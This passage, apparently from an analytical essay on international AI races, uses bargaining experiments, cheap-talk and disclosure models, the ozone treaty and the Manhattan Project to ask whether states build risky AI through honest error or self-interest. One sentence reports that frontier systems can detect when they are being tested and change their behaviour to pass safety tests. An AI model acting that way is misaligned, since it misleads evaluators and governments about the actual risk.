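Other remedies did little. People whom the researchers told about the bias expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think that they themselves were immune. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment in which offering 100 euros for accurate predictions did not reduce the bias. In their own study of 468 law students, listing weaknesses reduced the bias in predictions but not in judgments of what was fair. A similar exercise failed in a study they describe of practising lawyers with real cases. The researchers who ran that study suggested that people resist such corrections more when they have more invested in the outcome, which would make the corrections less useful for governments with a lot at stake.

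The size of the effect is uncertain. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment. People who knew their roles from the start again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in 1995. Hippel and Hoeppner consider the replication successful, although their Bayesian analysis of the new data shifted most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein 1997) reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that also found biased judgments of fairness. Autor cautions that the study's survey answers may have been strategic.

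Self-interest may not be the whole cause either. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) studied 391 law students who were randomly assigned roles in a mock Supreme Court case. Afterwards, 50 percent of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20 percent of those who had argued against it and 40 percent of those who had played judges. The students had spent as little as 40 minutes on the case and had no stake in the real outcome. A reminder to answer as neutral observers had no detectable effect.

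Since the bias outlasted the role, Spamann thinks it may come from building a one-sided argument. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* offers a similar explanation for why an auditor who has argued that a client should keep her firm may later judge that client too kindly. The arguments she made come to mind more easily than others. An official who spends years making the case for an AI programme could likewise come to believe it is safe, without expecting any personal gain.

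### Warnings that would mean giving up a policy

Political scientists have found similar behaviour among leaders in crises, though they disagree about the cause. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis doubted that wishful thinking was as common as many assumed. He put more weight on expectations, because leaders often see what they expect to see, even when it is unwelcome. *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985), which he wrote with Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, gives motivated errors a larger role.

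Lebow argued in *Between Peace and War* (1981) that leaders sometimes adopt a dangerous policy because they see no acceptable alternative. Backing down might cost them office or leave their country exposed. If they are then warned that the policy will fail, they have to choose between two outcomes they dread. They can avoid the choice by deciding that the warning is not serious.

One of Lebow's cases is the American advance into North Korea in 1950. After a successful landing at Inchon in September, the Truman administration decided to send troops across the 38th parallel, the old dividing line, and unify the country. In the early hours of 3 October, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel. The administration soon received the message and largely treated it as a bluff. On 15 October, General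 Douglas MacArthur told President Truman that there was very little chance of Chinese intervention. Within days, Chinese troops began crossing the border in force, and by the end of the year they had driven the United Nations forces out of almost all of North Korea.

Taking Zhou seriously would have meant giving up a victory that seemed close. Congressional elections were weeks away, and Republicans were accusing the administration of weakness towards communism.

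But American officials also had good reasons to doubt China's threat to intervene. They considered Panikkar too sympathetic to Beijing. China could easily have made the threat without meaning it, and the threat came just before a United Nations vote on Korea that China had reason to influence. China had also stayed out of the war in the summer, when its intervention could have done more damage, and in mid-October the Central Intelligence Agency judged that the best time to intervene had passed.

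Zhou's warning may look unmistakable now only because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more foreseeable than they were. Suppose a government receives twenty threats, correctly estimates that each has a 10 percent chance of being serious, and ignores them all. About two will turn out to be serious, and historians will study those two. The government will seem to have missed obvious warnings even though its estimates were right.

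Hindsight accounts for less of the apparent error in the following weeks. From late October, United Nations troops were fighting Chinese units and taking Chinese prisoners, yet MacArthur launched an offensive on 24 November that he hoped would end the war. This evidence was still ambiguous, because the Chinese had broken off the fighting earlier that month. Korea is therefore a plausible case of motivated belief, but the record also fits an honest misjudgment of an uncertain situation.

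The bargaining experiments avoid this difficulty. As Spamann points out, if people randomly assigned to opposite sides make systematically different predictions, some of them must be biased, whatever the right answer is. Nobody can randomly assign governments to AI programmes. A state may think its system is safe because it wants to build it, or it may be building it because it already thought it was safe. The unilateralist's curse also predicts that the states that build will be unusually optimistic, even if their interests have no effect on their beliefs.

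### Better judges or a smaller prize

If interests distort beliefs, giving two governments the same safety tests may not bring their estimates together. The plaintiffs and defendants had identical files and still disagreed. But in experiments on fairness, Konow (2004), in *Blind Spots*, found that information made people more impartial, contrary to the conventional wisdom.

A government could also copy the remedy that worked for the business students and have its developers list the ways a system might fail before they estimate the risk. The result for practising lawyers suggests this may not be enough when the stakes are high. States already know which of them leads in AI, so nobody can hide their roles from them. But before anyone runs the tests, they could agree on which results would stop a deployment, because neither side would yet know whose system will fail.

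A state could also let someone else judge. Suppose that, in the earlier example, Arcadia has a bias of 1 towards a harmful project and an outside assessor has no bias. Arcadia acts wrongly 50 percent of the time if it relies on its own estimate, 24 percent if it averages its estimate with the assessor's, and 16 percent if it simply follows the assessor. On these numbers, deferring to a neutral party is better than compromising with it. This assumes that the assessor is as well informed as Arcadia, which is unlikely if Arcadia's companies control access to the models.

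Assessors can also become biased toward whoever hires them. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settling lawsuits, cites a finding that psychologists who believed the prosecution had hired them gave criminal defendants higher risk scores than those who believed the defence had, though both groups were given the same facts. A government that pays for its own AI safety assessments might therefore get reassuring results even from experts who are trying to be fair. Appointing assessors jointly or at random would reduce this bias.

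Shrinking the prize would change both the state's belief and its interest. In the illustration at the start, cutting Arcadia's gain from 4 to 1 lowers the highest true risk at which it builds from 39 to 12 percent. About 21 of those 27 points come from the lower break-even risk, and the other 6 come from seeing the danger more clearly. The second effect might be smaller in practice. Spamann's students developed a bias when they had nothing to gain, so a ministry whose job is to promote an AI programme might keep underestimating its risks even after the prize shrank.

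## Whether shared information changes what states do

Better information should correct an honest error, but its effect depends on what it is about. Credible evidence of danger gives a state a reason to slow down. News about a rival's progress can lead a state to speed up or slow down, and a state may learn nothing from a rival's account of its own plans.

### When two estimates must meet

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior (the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence) must have equal estimates of an event's probability if those estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. The theorem holds even if the two have seen different evidence.

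Suppose Arcadia and Ruritania both start with a 20 percent estimate that a new system is dangerous, and each secretly runs its own safety test. A dangerous system fails such a test 80 percent of the time, and a safe one fails it 20 percent of the time. The system passes Arcadia's test, so Arcadia's estimate falls to 6 percent. It fails Ruritania's test, so Ruritania's rises to 50 percent. When the governments announce these figures, each can work out the other's test result. The two results cancel out, and both governments return to 20 percent without exchanging any test data. Averaging their estimates, as in the curse model, would have given them 28 percent.

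The result depends on both states starting with the same prior. If Arcadia had started at 1 percent and Ruritania at 50, the same two tests would leave them at 1 and 50 percent, even though each knew the other's evidence. The real situation with AI may be close to this, since experts who read the same research have different expectations about what future systems will do.

More evidence can still help. If the system failed both tests, Arcadia's estimate would rise to 14 percent and Ruritania's to 94 percent. After four failures, the estimates would be 72 percent and over 99 percent. The two governments do not need to agree for the evidence to change what one of them does. If Arcadia's break-even risk were 10 percent, it would stop after two failures, even though it would still think Ruritania far too pessimistic.

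States cannot measure the probability of an AI catastrophe through repeated trials, and tests are an imperfect substitute. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, frontier systems can frequently detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. A system that behaves well only during tests could pass both countries' tests and lead both to agree on an estimate of the risk that is too low.

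Aumann's theorem also assumes that each side knows the other's actual estimate. Governments know only the estimates that other governments announce, and a government that wants to influence its rival has a reason to misstate its own.

### Why a rival's warning carries little weight

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of this problem. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message. The receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. The message is cheap talk, meaning that the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it.

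Suppose Ruritania has discovered how dangerous a new kind of AI is, and Arcadia has not. Let t be the danger on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. If Arcadia knew t, it would want to slow its programme by t. Ruritania wants Arcadia to slow down by t + b, because it also gains when a competitor falls behind. Arcadia knows the size of this bias, b. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between how much Arcadia slows down and how much that side wants it to.

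If Arcadia believed every report, Ruritania would always add b to the truth. Arcadia would expect this and stop taking the reports at face value. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows that a cruder message can still work. Ruritania reports only whether the danger is "low" or "high", with the dividing line at some value c. After "low", Arcadia's best guess is the middle of the lower range, c/2, and after "high" it is (1 + c)/2. When the danger is exactly c, Ruritania must have no preference between the two messages, so the outcome it wants, c + b, must lie halfway between Arcadia's two responses:

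c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the dividing line is at 0.3. Arcadia slows down by 0.15 when it hears "low" and by 0.65 when it hears "high". With a smaller bias, Ruritania can use more than two messages. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the general rule that each range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias. The table applies this rule, and its last column shows the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the true danger and Arcadia's response.

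| Ruritania's bias | Most messages it can credibly use | Dividing lines | Arcadia's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | Six, closer together at the low end | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.29 |

From a bias of 0.25 upwards, Arcadia learns nothing and does best to ignore whatever Ruritania tells it.

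Reassurance is more informative than alarm in this model. A state that wants its rival to slow down has little reason to call a danger low unless it is, so Arcadia can take "low" seriously. "High" covers everything from 0.3 to 1, so Arcadia's response falls furthest short when the danger is most severe. If the true danger is 0.95, Ruritania cannot credibly convey that it is extreme, and Arcadia slows down by only 0.65.

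Ruritania suffers from this too. With a bias of 0.1, its average loss is 0.041. Only 0.01 of that comes from the two states wanting different things, and the rest comes from Arcadia's uncertainty. If Ruritania could commit to telling the truth, both states would be better off.

It is hard to say how large the bias is between real AI rivals. Wolitzky notes that a sender can reveal everything when interests are identical and nothing useful when one side's gain is always the other's loss. States that both fear a catastrophe and both want to lead in AI fall between these extremes. Governments also hear from biased senders at home. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that much of the American lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry, which gains from competitive policies and has privileged access to information.

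Fearon gives two main explanations for why rational states fight wars that leave both worse off. One is that states have private information about their capabilities and their resolve (how much they are willing to risk), and an incentive to misrepresent it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, one of his cases, Russian leaders expected to win easily, while Japanese commanders, who had better intelligence, thought their chances were about even. Japan could not simply correct the Russians. They would have had little reason to believe a claim of strength, and to prove it Japan would have had to reveal the plans on which its chances depended.

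Secrets about payoffs can also prevent a bargain. Powell describes a trade-off between risk and return: a more generous offer is more likely to succeed but gives up more. Suppose Ruritania expects to lose 1.08 if Arcadia builds, and would pay Arcadia not to. Ruritania knows that building is worth either 0.2 or 0.8 to Arcadia, with equal probability. If it offers 0.8, Arcadia always accepts and Ruritania loses 0.8. If it offers 0.2, Arcadia accepts half the time and Ruritania loses 0.64 on average. Ruritania therefore makes the low offer, and half the time Arcadia builds although a deal was possible. Arcadia could prevent this by revealing its true value, but it would claim 0.8 in either case.

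### Evidence that a rival can check

Unlike cheap talk, verifiable information can be withheld but not faked. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that this can lead senders to disclose even unfavorable information. Suppose Arcadia wants other states to think its system is safe and can prove the true danger t, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it chooses. If it says nothing, others might at first assume an average danger of 0.5. Arcadia would then gain by disclosing any value below 0.5, so others infer from silence that the danger is between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 on average. Now Arcadia gains by disclosing anything below 0.75. The reasoning continues until Arcadia would hide only the maximum danger, and others infer that danger from silence.

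Arcadia's silence strongly suggests that its evidence is unfavorable only if others know it has the evidence and disclosure would not harm it. Neither condition is certain with AI. A government may truthfully say that it has not run a particular test. The results of a test of hacking ability would also show a rival what the system can do, so even a state with a fairly safe system has an honest reason to keep them secret.

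Even unverifiable statements can be useful if they compare dangers. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two products and wants to sell one, but does not care which. The seller cannot credibly say that both are excellent, but has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the customer raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Likewise, Arcadia may doubt what Ruritania says about the overall danger of AI but believe it when it says that stolen models are a bigger problem than accidents, provided Ruritania does not gain more from Arcadia's work on one than on the other.

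A receiver with two informed senders can also check one against the other. In another of Wolitzky's examples, the receiver responds to any disagreement between two senders with an action that both dislike, so each tells the truth as long as it expects the other to. An assessment written jointly by American and Chinese experts could work partly this way, since each country's experts would object to a claim that served only the other country. The check fails if both sides gain from the same distortion, such as the claim that someone can build the technology safely.

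### Knowing how close a rival is

Information about a rival's capabilities raises a different problem, because even accurate information can make a state take more risks. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that are racing to build a powerful military technology. Each has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s from 0 to 1, which is the probability that its system will work without a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is k = x − s. State 1 beats state 2 with probability

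e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

With a performance lead of 0.1, a state has a 52 percent chance of winning if decisiveness, m, is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 88 percent if m is 20. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − η if its rival does, where η is enmity. Both states get 0 in a disaster. If enmity is 0.9, a rival's safe win is worth only 0.1 to a state.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three conditions. In the first, neither state knows its own capability or the other's. In the second, each knows only its own, and in the third, both capabilities are public.

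Public knowledge makes states compete less when it shows they are far apart, because the leader is comfortably ahead and the laggard has little to gain by cutting corners. When it shows they are close, they sacrifice safety to get in front. The table shows both effects in the extreme case where the smallest lead decides the race. It uses the paper's formulas, with enmity set to 0.9 and the leader's capability set to 1.

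| Rival's capability | Chance of disaster if capabilities are public | Chance of disaster if each state knows only its own |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 94% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 47% |

A leader takes the same moderate risk every time if it cannot see its rival, but is either very careful or very reckless if it can.

Over the whole range of possible rivals, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 1.44, private knowledge becomes safer once decisiveness (m) rises above 6. Below that level, luck plays a large part in who wins, so close rivals gain little by sacrificing safety, but above it a small sacrifice is likely to win the race.

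Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge. In the extreme case, with the same enmity and range of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 20 percent if states know nothing and 49 percent if each knows only its own capability. A state that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, while one that does not know its own capability is less sure that taking risks will help. The 20 percent figure assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are just as dangerous, each state benefits less from its own caution, and the figure rises to 56 percent. AI may be closer to this second case, because several developers test and release powerful systems while the race is still going on.

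Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. If they are right, publishing what each country's AI systems can do might make a race safer in its early years but more dangerous just before it ends. A belief that progress is rapid and certain could have the same effect as real decisiveness, since states act on what they believe.

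### The missile gap and Sputnik

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with two episodes from the Cold War. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the United States would accept that it was far behind and give up competing. The US Air Force did privately estimate that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, but the United States responded by building its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had about 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that openness about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the build-up.

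The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in the same month offers the opposite lesson, because accurate information about a close rival started a race. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent. Sputnik showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States put its own satellite into orbit four months later.

The missile case is weaker evidence than it looks, however. The United States knew by 1961 that it was ahead, yet it kept building and had over 1,000 missiles by 1965. If the build-up had resulted only from an honest error about Soviet strength, it should have stopped once the error was corrected. Military commitments, domestic politics or a wish for superiority may have kept it going. The two episodes are also hard to separate, because a Soviet intercontinental missile carried Sputnik into orbit. Americans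 learned from the launch that a rival was close in space technology and that their cities might soon be within range.

AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles. Reconnaissance satellites could settle how many missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961, but a photograph of a data centre cannot show how capable the models inside it are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and frequently wrong, and warns that different states are likely to draw different conclusions about the balance of power.

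### Promises about what a state will do

A state's intentions are private information, and a promise of restraint may not reveal them even in the trust dilemma. In the payoff table for that game, if Ruritania secretly plans to race, it gets 2 if Arcadia holds back and 1 if Arcadia races. If Ruritania plans to hold back, it gets 10 if Arcadia also holds back and 0 if Arcadia races. Ruritania wants Arcadia to hold back in both cases, so it would promise restraint whatever it planned to do. Aumann made this point about games with this structure in 1990. It is an instance of a general result in Wolitzky's lecture that a sender's messages convey no information when the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is.

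A promise may still help in practice. In a trust dilemma, Ruritania would want to keep its promise if Arcadia believed it. Gary Charness tested Aumann's argument in laboratory games in 2000 and found that players reached the better outcome much more often when one of them could announce a choice before making it. In a prisoner's dilemma, Ruritania would break the promise even if Arcadia believed it. Talk can therefore help states that already want restraint, but Arcadia would have to know which game Ruritania was playing. Ruritania would call it a trust dilemma either way.

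An action is better evidence of a state's honesty if it would hurt a cheating state more than an honest one. For example, letting foreign inspectors into data centres is a much larger sacrifice for a government with a secret project than for one with nothing to hide.

### Two explanations of the ozone treaty

The agreement to protect the ozone layer is the best-known case in which scientific evidence seems to have changed what states did. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs. In 1990, they agreed to phase out CFCs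 by 2000.

Peter Haas (1992), in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons*, credits much of this to an epistemic community, a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and a view of what to do about it. Atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence, took it to governments and companies, and helped write the policies. According to Haas, they had their greatest effect by influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, whose decisions then changed everyone else's choices.

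*The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta, 1994) explains states' positions by how much environmental damage would hurt them and how much it would cost to prevent. It sorts states into four groups based on these two factors.

| | Low cost of cutting pollution | High cost of cutting pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Low vulnerability | Bystander | Dragger, which resists a treaty |
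| High vulnerability | Pusher, which campaigns for a treaty | Intermediate |

They found that this scheme broadly fitted the positions states took on CFCs and on sulphur emissions in Europe. The scheme closely resembles the break-even rule, with vulnerability corresponding to the loss from a disaster and the cost of cutting pollution corresponding to the gain a state gives up.

American calculations support the interest-based account. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying with the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of over $1.3 trillion even if no other country took part. On those figures, a government that cared only about its own citizens would have acted alone. But the benefits consisted largely of prevented skin cancers, which nobody could have estimated without the scientists' work, so the United States learned what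 its interests were from the shared evidence.

The two accounts predict different responses when evidence changes but costs do not. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify a drastic cut in CFCs. On 15 March, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had declined over the Northern Hemisphere, and within ten days DuPont announced it would phase out production. The cost of substitutes cannot have changed much in three weeks, so the new evidence probably affected the decision. But DuPont was well placed to sell the substitutes, which made the evidence easier to accept.

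China and India are the clearest case of shared information not being enough. They had access to the same science as the countries that signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances in 1987, but did not join then. They joined after richer countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay for the move away from these substances, with extra money if China and India took part. Both had asked for help with the cost, though more evidence might eventually have persuaded them too.

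On ozone, the science persuaded states that could already act cheaply, while states facing high costs acted because they were paid. On frontier AI, the United States and China resemble the intermediate states, since both could lose a great deal in a catastrophe but would also give up a great deal by stopping. Countries that share the danger but have no frontier developers are more like the pushers. The ozone case suggests that scientific reports will persuade those countries first, although they have the least power to stop anyone from building.

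### What scientific assessments of AI can supply

By 2026 governments had two regular international assessments of AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The United Nations' scientific panel, which the General Assembly established in 2025, covers AI's opportunities and effects as well as its risks. Neither recommends particular policies.

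These reports can correct some honest errors about the danger. They give every government the same evidence, and their authors come from many countries, so readers have less reason to distrust them than to distrust a rival's own warnings. But both mainly review existing research, and they depend on what developers choose to reveal. They have not produced agreement on the probability of catastrophe, and AI has no equivalent of the measurements over Antarctica, which showed that damage had already begun. Records of real accidents may come closest, and the channel for AI incidents that the United States announced with China in September 2026 could help the two countries share them.

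The assessments contain much less information about rivals. The General Assembly limited its panel to non-military uses of AI, and neither body can inspect secret programmes or find out what a government plans to do. A state that races because it distrusts its rival would find little in either report to reassure it. The ozone scientists also had allies inside the agencies that made policy, and a report that reaches officials without such allies is likely to have less influence.

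States could share methods for making AI safe as well as evidence that it is dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that every state has a reason to do so, because none wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The paper calls such sharing the "flipside" of the unilateralist's curse, because one state can protect everyone by solving the problem and sharing its solution. If each of five states independently has a 30 percent chance of finding a solution, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent.

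Sharing a safety technique avoids the difficulties of cheap talk if the receiving state can test the technique. Sharing is weaker as a sign of good intentions, though the paper also recommends it for that purpose. A state determined to win the race would also want its rival's systems to be safe, so it might share the same techniques as a state that wanted to stop. Sharing would reveal more about intentions if the technique also made AI more capable, because the sharing state would give up part of its lead.

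Safer technology can also change states' decisions to build. In the earlier example with a break-even risk of 10 percent, a shared technique that cut the agreed risk from 20 to 8 percent would turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. If the two states would have raced anyway, the technique would cut the chance of catastrophe by more than half. If they would have held back, it would raise that chance from zero to 8 percent, even though neither government is mistaken about the facts.

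## How to tell error from interest in past weapons programmes

A state can make the same choice because its risk estimate is low or because its break-even risk is high, so outsiders cannot tell which from the choice alone. Economists call this an identification problem. Past weapons programmes provide more evidence than a single decision, because historians can follow a government's decisions over many years and sometimes read what its officials wrote in secret.

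### Why a choice to build reveals so little

Another way to write the break-even rule is that a state builds if

p/(1 − p) × L/B < 1.

The first fraction is the odds of catastrophe, and the second is the loss from a catastrophe compared with the gain from success. Only their product affects the decision. A state that puts the odds at 1 to 19 (a 5 percent risk) and would lose 9 times what it could gain gets a product of 0.47. A state that puts the odds at 2 to 19 (a 9.5 percent risk) and would lose 4.5 times what it could gain gets the same product. Both states build, although the first is more optimistic and the second has less to lose.

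Even a change of course may not distinguish error from interest. Suppose the system fails a safety test that dangerous systems are four times as likely to fail as safe ones. By Bayes' rule, both states multiply their odds by four, so both products rise to 1.9 and both states stop. The difference appears only when the evidence is strong enough to bring the two estimates together. If both states came to estimate the risk at 15 percent, the optimistic one would stop, because its break-even risk is 10 percent, while the other would keep building, because its break-even risk is 18 percent.

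### What each view predicts

The table lists five kinds of evidence and what each of the four views would lead an observer to expect from a state that builds.

| Evidence | Good-faith error | Conflicting interests | Distrust | Motivated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to shared evidence that settles the size of the risk | Stops if the risk is above its break-even point | Continues at risks that other states reject | Needs less confidence in its rival as the risk rises, but still watches the rival | Disputes or ignores unwelcome evidence |
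| Effect of more capable states | Someone is more likely to go ahead | Each may become more or less reckless, depending on the contest | Restraint is harder, because each state must trust more rivals | Someone is more likely to go ahead, and pooling estimates may not help |
| Offers of inspection or compensation | Accepts inspection, and needs no payment once it sees the danger | Resists inspection that would bind it, but stops for a large enough payment | Welcomes mutual inspection and needs no payment | Sees little need for inspection, and asks a high price to stop |
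| Secrecy | Has little reason to hide its view of the risk | Hides work that would provoke others | Hides its weaknesses, but wants to prove its restraint | Keeps critics away from the evidence |
| Private records compared with public statements | Both give the same low estimate | Private estimates may be higher than public ones | Both dwell on what the rival might do | Both give the same low estimate, and officials explain warnings away |

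Offers of mutual inspection are the best way to separate distrust from conflicting interests, because a state that hopes to pull ahead has much more to lose by accepting than one that only distrusts its rivals. The number of capable states also affects trust. If each rival independently has an 80 percent chance of holding back, a state facing four rivals can be only 41 percent confident that all of them will.

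Motivated belief is hard to distinguish from good-faith error, because in both cases officials sincerely think the project is safe. A single low estimate of the risk is not enough to tell them apart, but a pattern might be. For example, a government's risk estimates might fall whenever it stands to gain more from the project, or the officials who run a programme might be consistently more optimistic than colleagues who have read the same reports and have nothing to gain.

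### A parallel from auctions

Economists who study auctions face a similar puzzle. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows how much, as with the right to drill for oil offshore. In a private-value auction, each bidder knows what the item is worth to it, and the values differ, as when people buy a painting to hang at home. The highest bidder for the oil risks the winner's curse, which is paying too much because it overestimated the item's value, while the highest bidder for the painting may simply like it most. The unilateralist's curse resembles the oil auction, and a conflict of interest resembles the painting auction.

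Bids alone may not show whether an auction has common or private values. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Quang Vuong showed in 1996 that private values that tend to be high or low together could produce any pattern of sealed bids that common values could. Economists therefore look at how bids change with the number of bidders.

Suppose each oil company's estimate of what the oil is worth may be wrong by up to $30 million in either direction, with every error equally likely, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. A company with no other information should bid its full estimate against one rival, $18 million below its estimate against four, and $24 million below against nine, because beating more rivals is a stronger sign that it has overestimated the oil. Someone buying a painting under the same rules should bid what it is worth to her, however many others are bidding.

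Another test compares bids with what the item turned out to be worth. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a study of federal auctions by Hendricks and colleagues, who could do this because they had records of the oil and gas that companies later extracted from each tract.

By analogy, a state that worries about being mistaken should become more cautious when it learns that several other capable states have examined a project and declined it. A state that wants a private advantage may instead see a chance to get ahead. But capable states are also competitors, and in Polborn's contest extra rivals can make everyone less reckless even if nobody has learned anything new about the danger. A state's greater caution could therefore come either from what it learned from the others' decisions or from facing more rivals.

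Economists also have hundreds of auctions to compare, while historians have only a few large weapons programmes. Economists can learn what a tract was worth from the oil it produced, but historians cannot conclude that a risk was small because no catastrophe followed, since a state that took a 30 percent risk would escape unharmed 70 percent of the time.

### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

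The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, is one of the few cases in which scientists considered whether their own work might end the world. The bomb would release energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei, a process called fission. *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Edward Teller, at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, raised the fear that the explosion might start a chain reaction of nuclear fusion in the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the warning to his superior, Arthur Compton.

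Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, described what followed in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei in the air were to fuse and found the reaction extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski and others later studied the problem in more detail and found that heated air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out.

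In one version of a well-known story, which Polborn quotes from the historian Richard Rhodes, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. If the story were true, it would solve the identification problem for one decision, because Compton would have stated both an estimate and a limit. By the break-even rule, the limit would mean that he considered the end of the world about 333,000 times as bad as the bomb was good.

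The story is doubtful, however. Horgan traces it to a 1959 magazine interview with Compton by the novelist Pearl Buck, who gave the odds as slightly less than one in three million, a ninth of the figure in Rhodes's version. Bethe later wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance of igniting the atmosphere. The number is therefore poor evidence of how much risk anyone on the project was willing to take.

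Polborn calls such an exact limit "pure fantasy" for a different reason. Whether the atmosphere can burn in this way is a fixed fact, so the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. Polborn suggests a realistic estimate might have been 1 percent, more than 3,000 times the limit in the story. Anyone who accepted both the limit and that estimate would have had to stop.

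A later mistake shows why physicists might have doubted their models. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which American scientists assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion. It contributed so much that the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. But the Castle Bravo scientists were trying to predict the actual yield, while those who had studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere deliberately exaggerated how easily nitrogen would react, and still found that the fire would go out.

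Later research confirmed that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way, so the project's leaders were right about the technology on this point, though possibly for bad reasons. Ord argues that the scientists were vulnerable to motivated thinking because the bomb would greatly benefit their country, and that wartime secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing their work. The scientists' pessimistic assumptions are evidence against motivated thinking, as is Oppenheimer's decision to report the danger at once. But nobody had the job of arguing that the bomb was too dangerous to test, and no other country had a say.

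Accounts of the scientists' private doubts conflict. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Teller privately urged the government to delay, and he and his fellow scientists remained worried until after the first test in July 1945. But Bethe remembered that Teller was very quickly convinced.

Even records from the time can be hard to interpret. In 1939, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard disagreed about whether to keep the possibility of a fission chain reaction secret. Ord points out that each considered his position the conservative one. To Fermi, being conservative meant playing down something that might not happen, while to Szilard it meant assuming it would happen and taking precautions. A historian who found the phrase "conservative estimate" in a secret file would have to work out which kind of caution the writer meant.

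That dispute is perhaps the best example of good-faith disagreement in the history of the bomb, since both men had fled fascism in Europe. Fermi agreed to accept a majority vote against publication. But Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in France published anyway, though Szilard had also asked them not to. One group's decision was enough to spread the news, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

German leaders heard of a similar danger. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote after the war that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had never given him a final answer on whether a chain reaction would stay under control. He also wrote that Hitler was not pleased by the thought of the Earth turning into a "glowing star". In 1942 Germany decided against a large effort to build a bomb.

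A decision not to build a weapon can be as ambiguous as a decision to build one. Germany's decision not to build an atomic bomb does not necessarily mean that Hitler tolerated less risk than the Americans did. *Are you really in a race?*, an online essay, gives two practical reasons for it. Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the labour and raw materials for other weapons. Since the expected gain was small, even a government that saw no danger to the atmosphere might have refused.

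### The race with Germany

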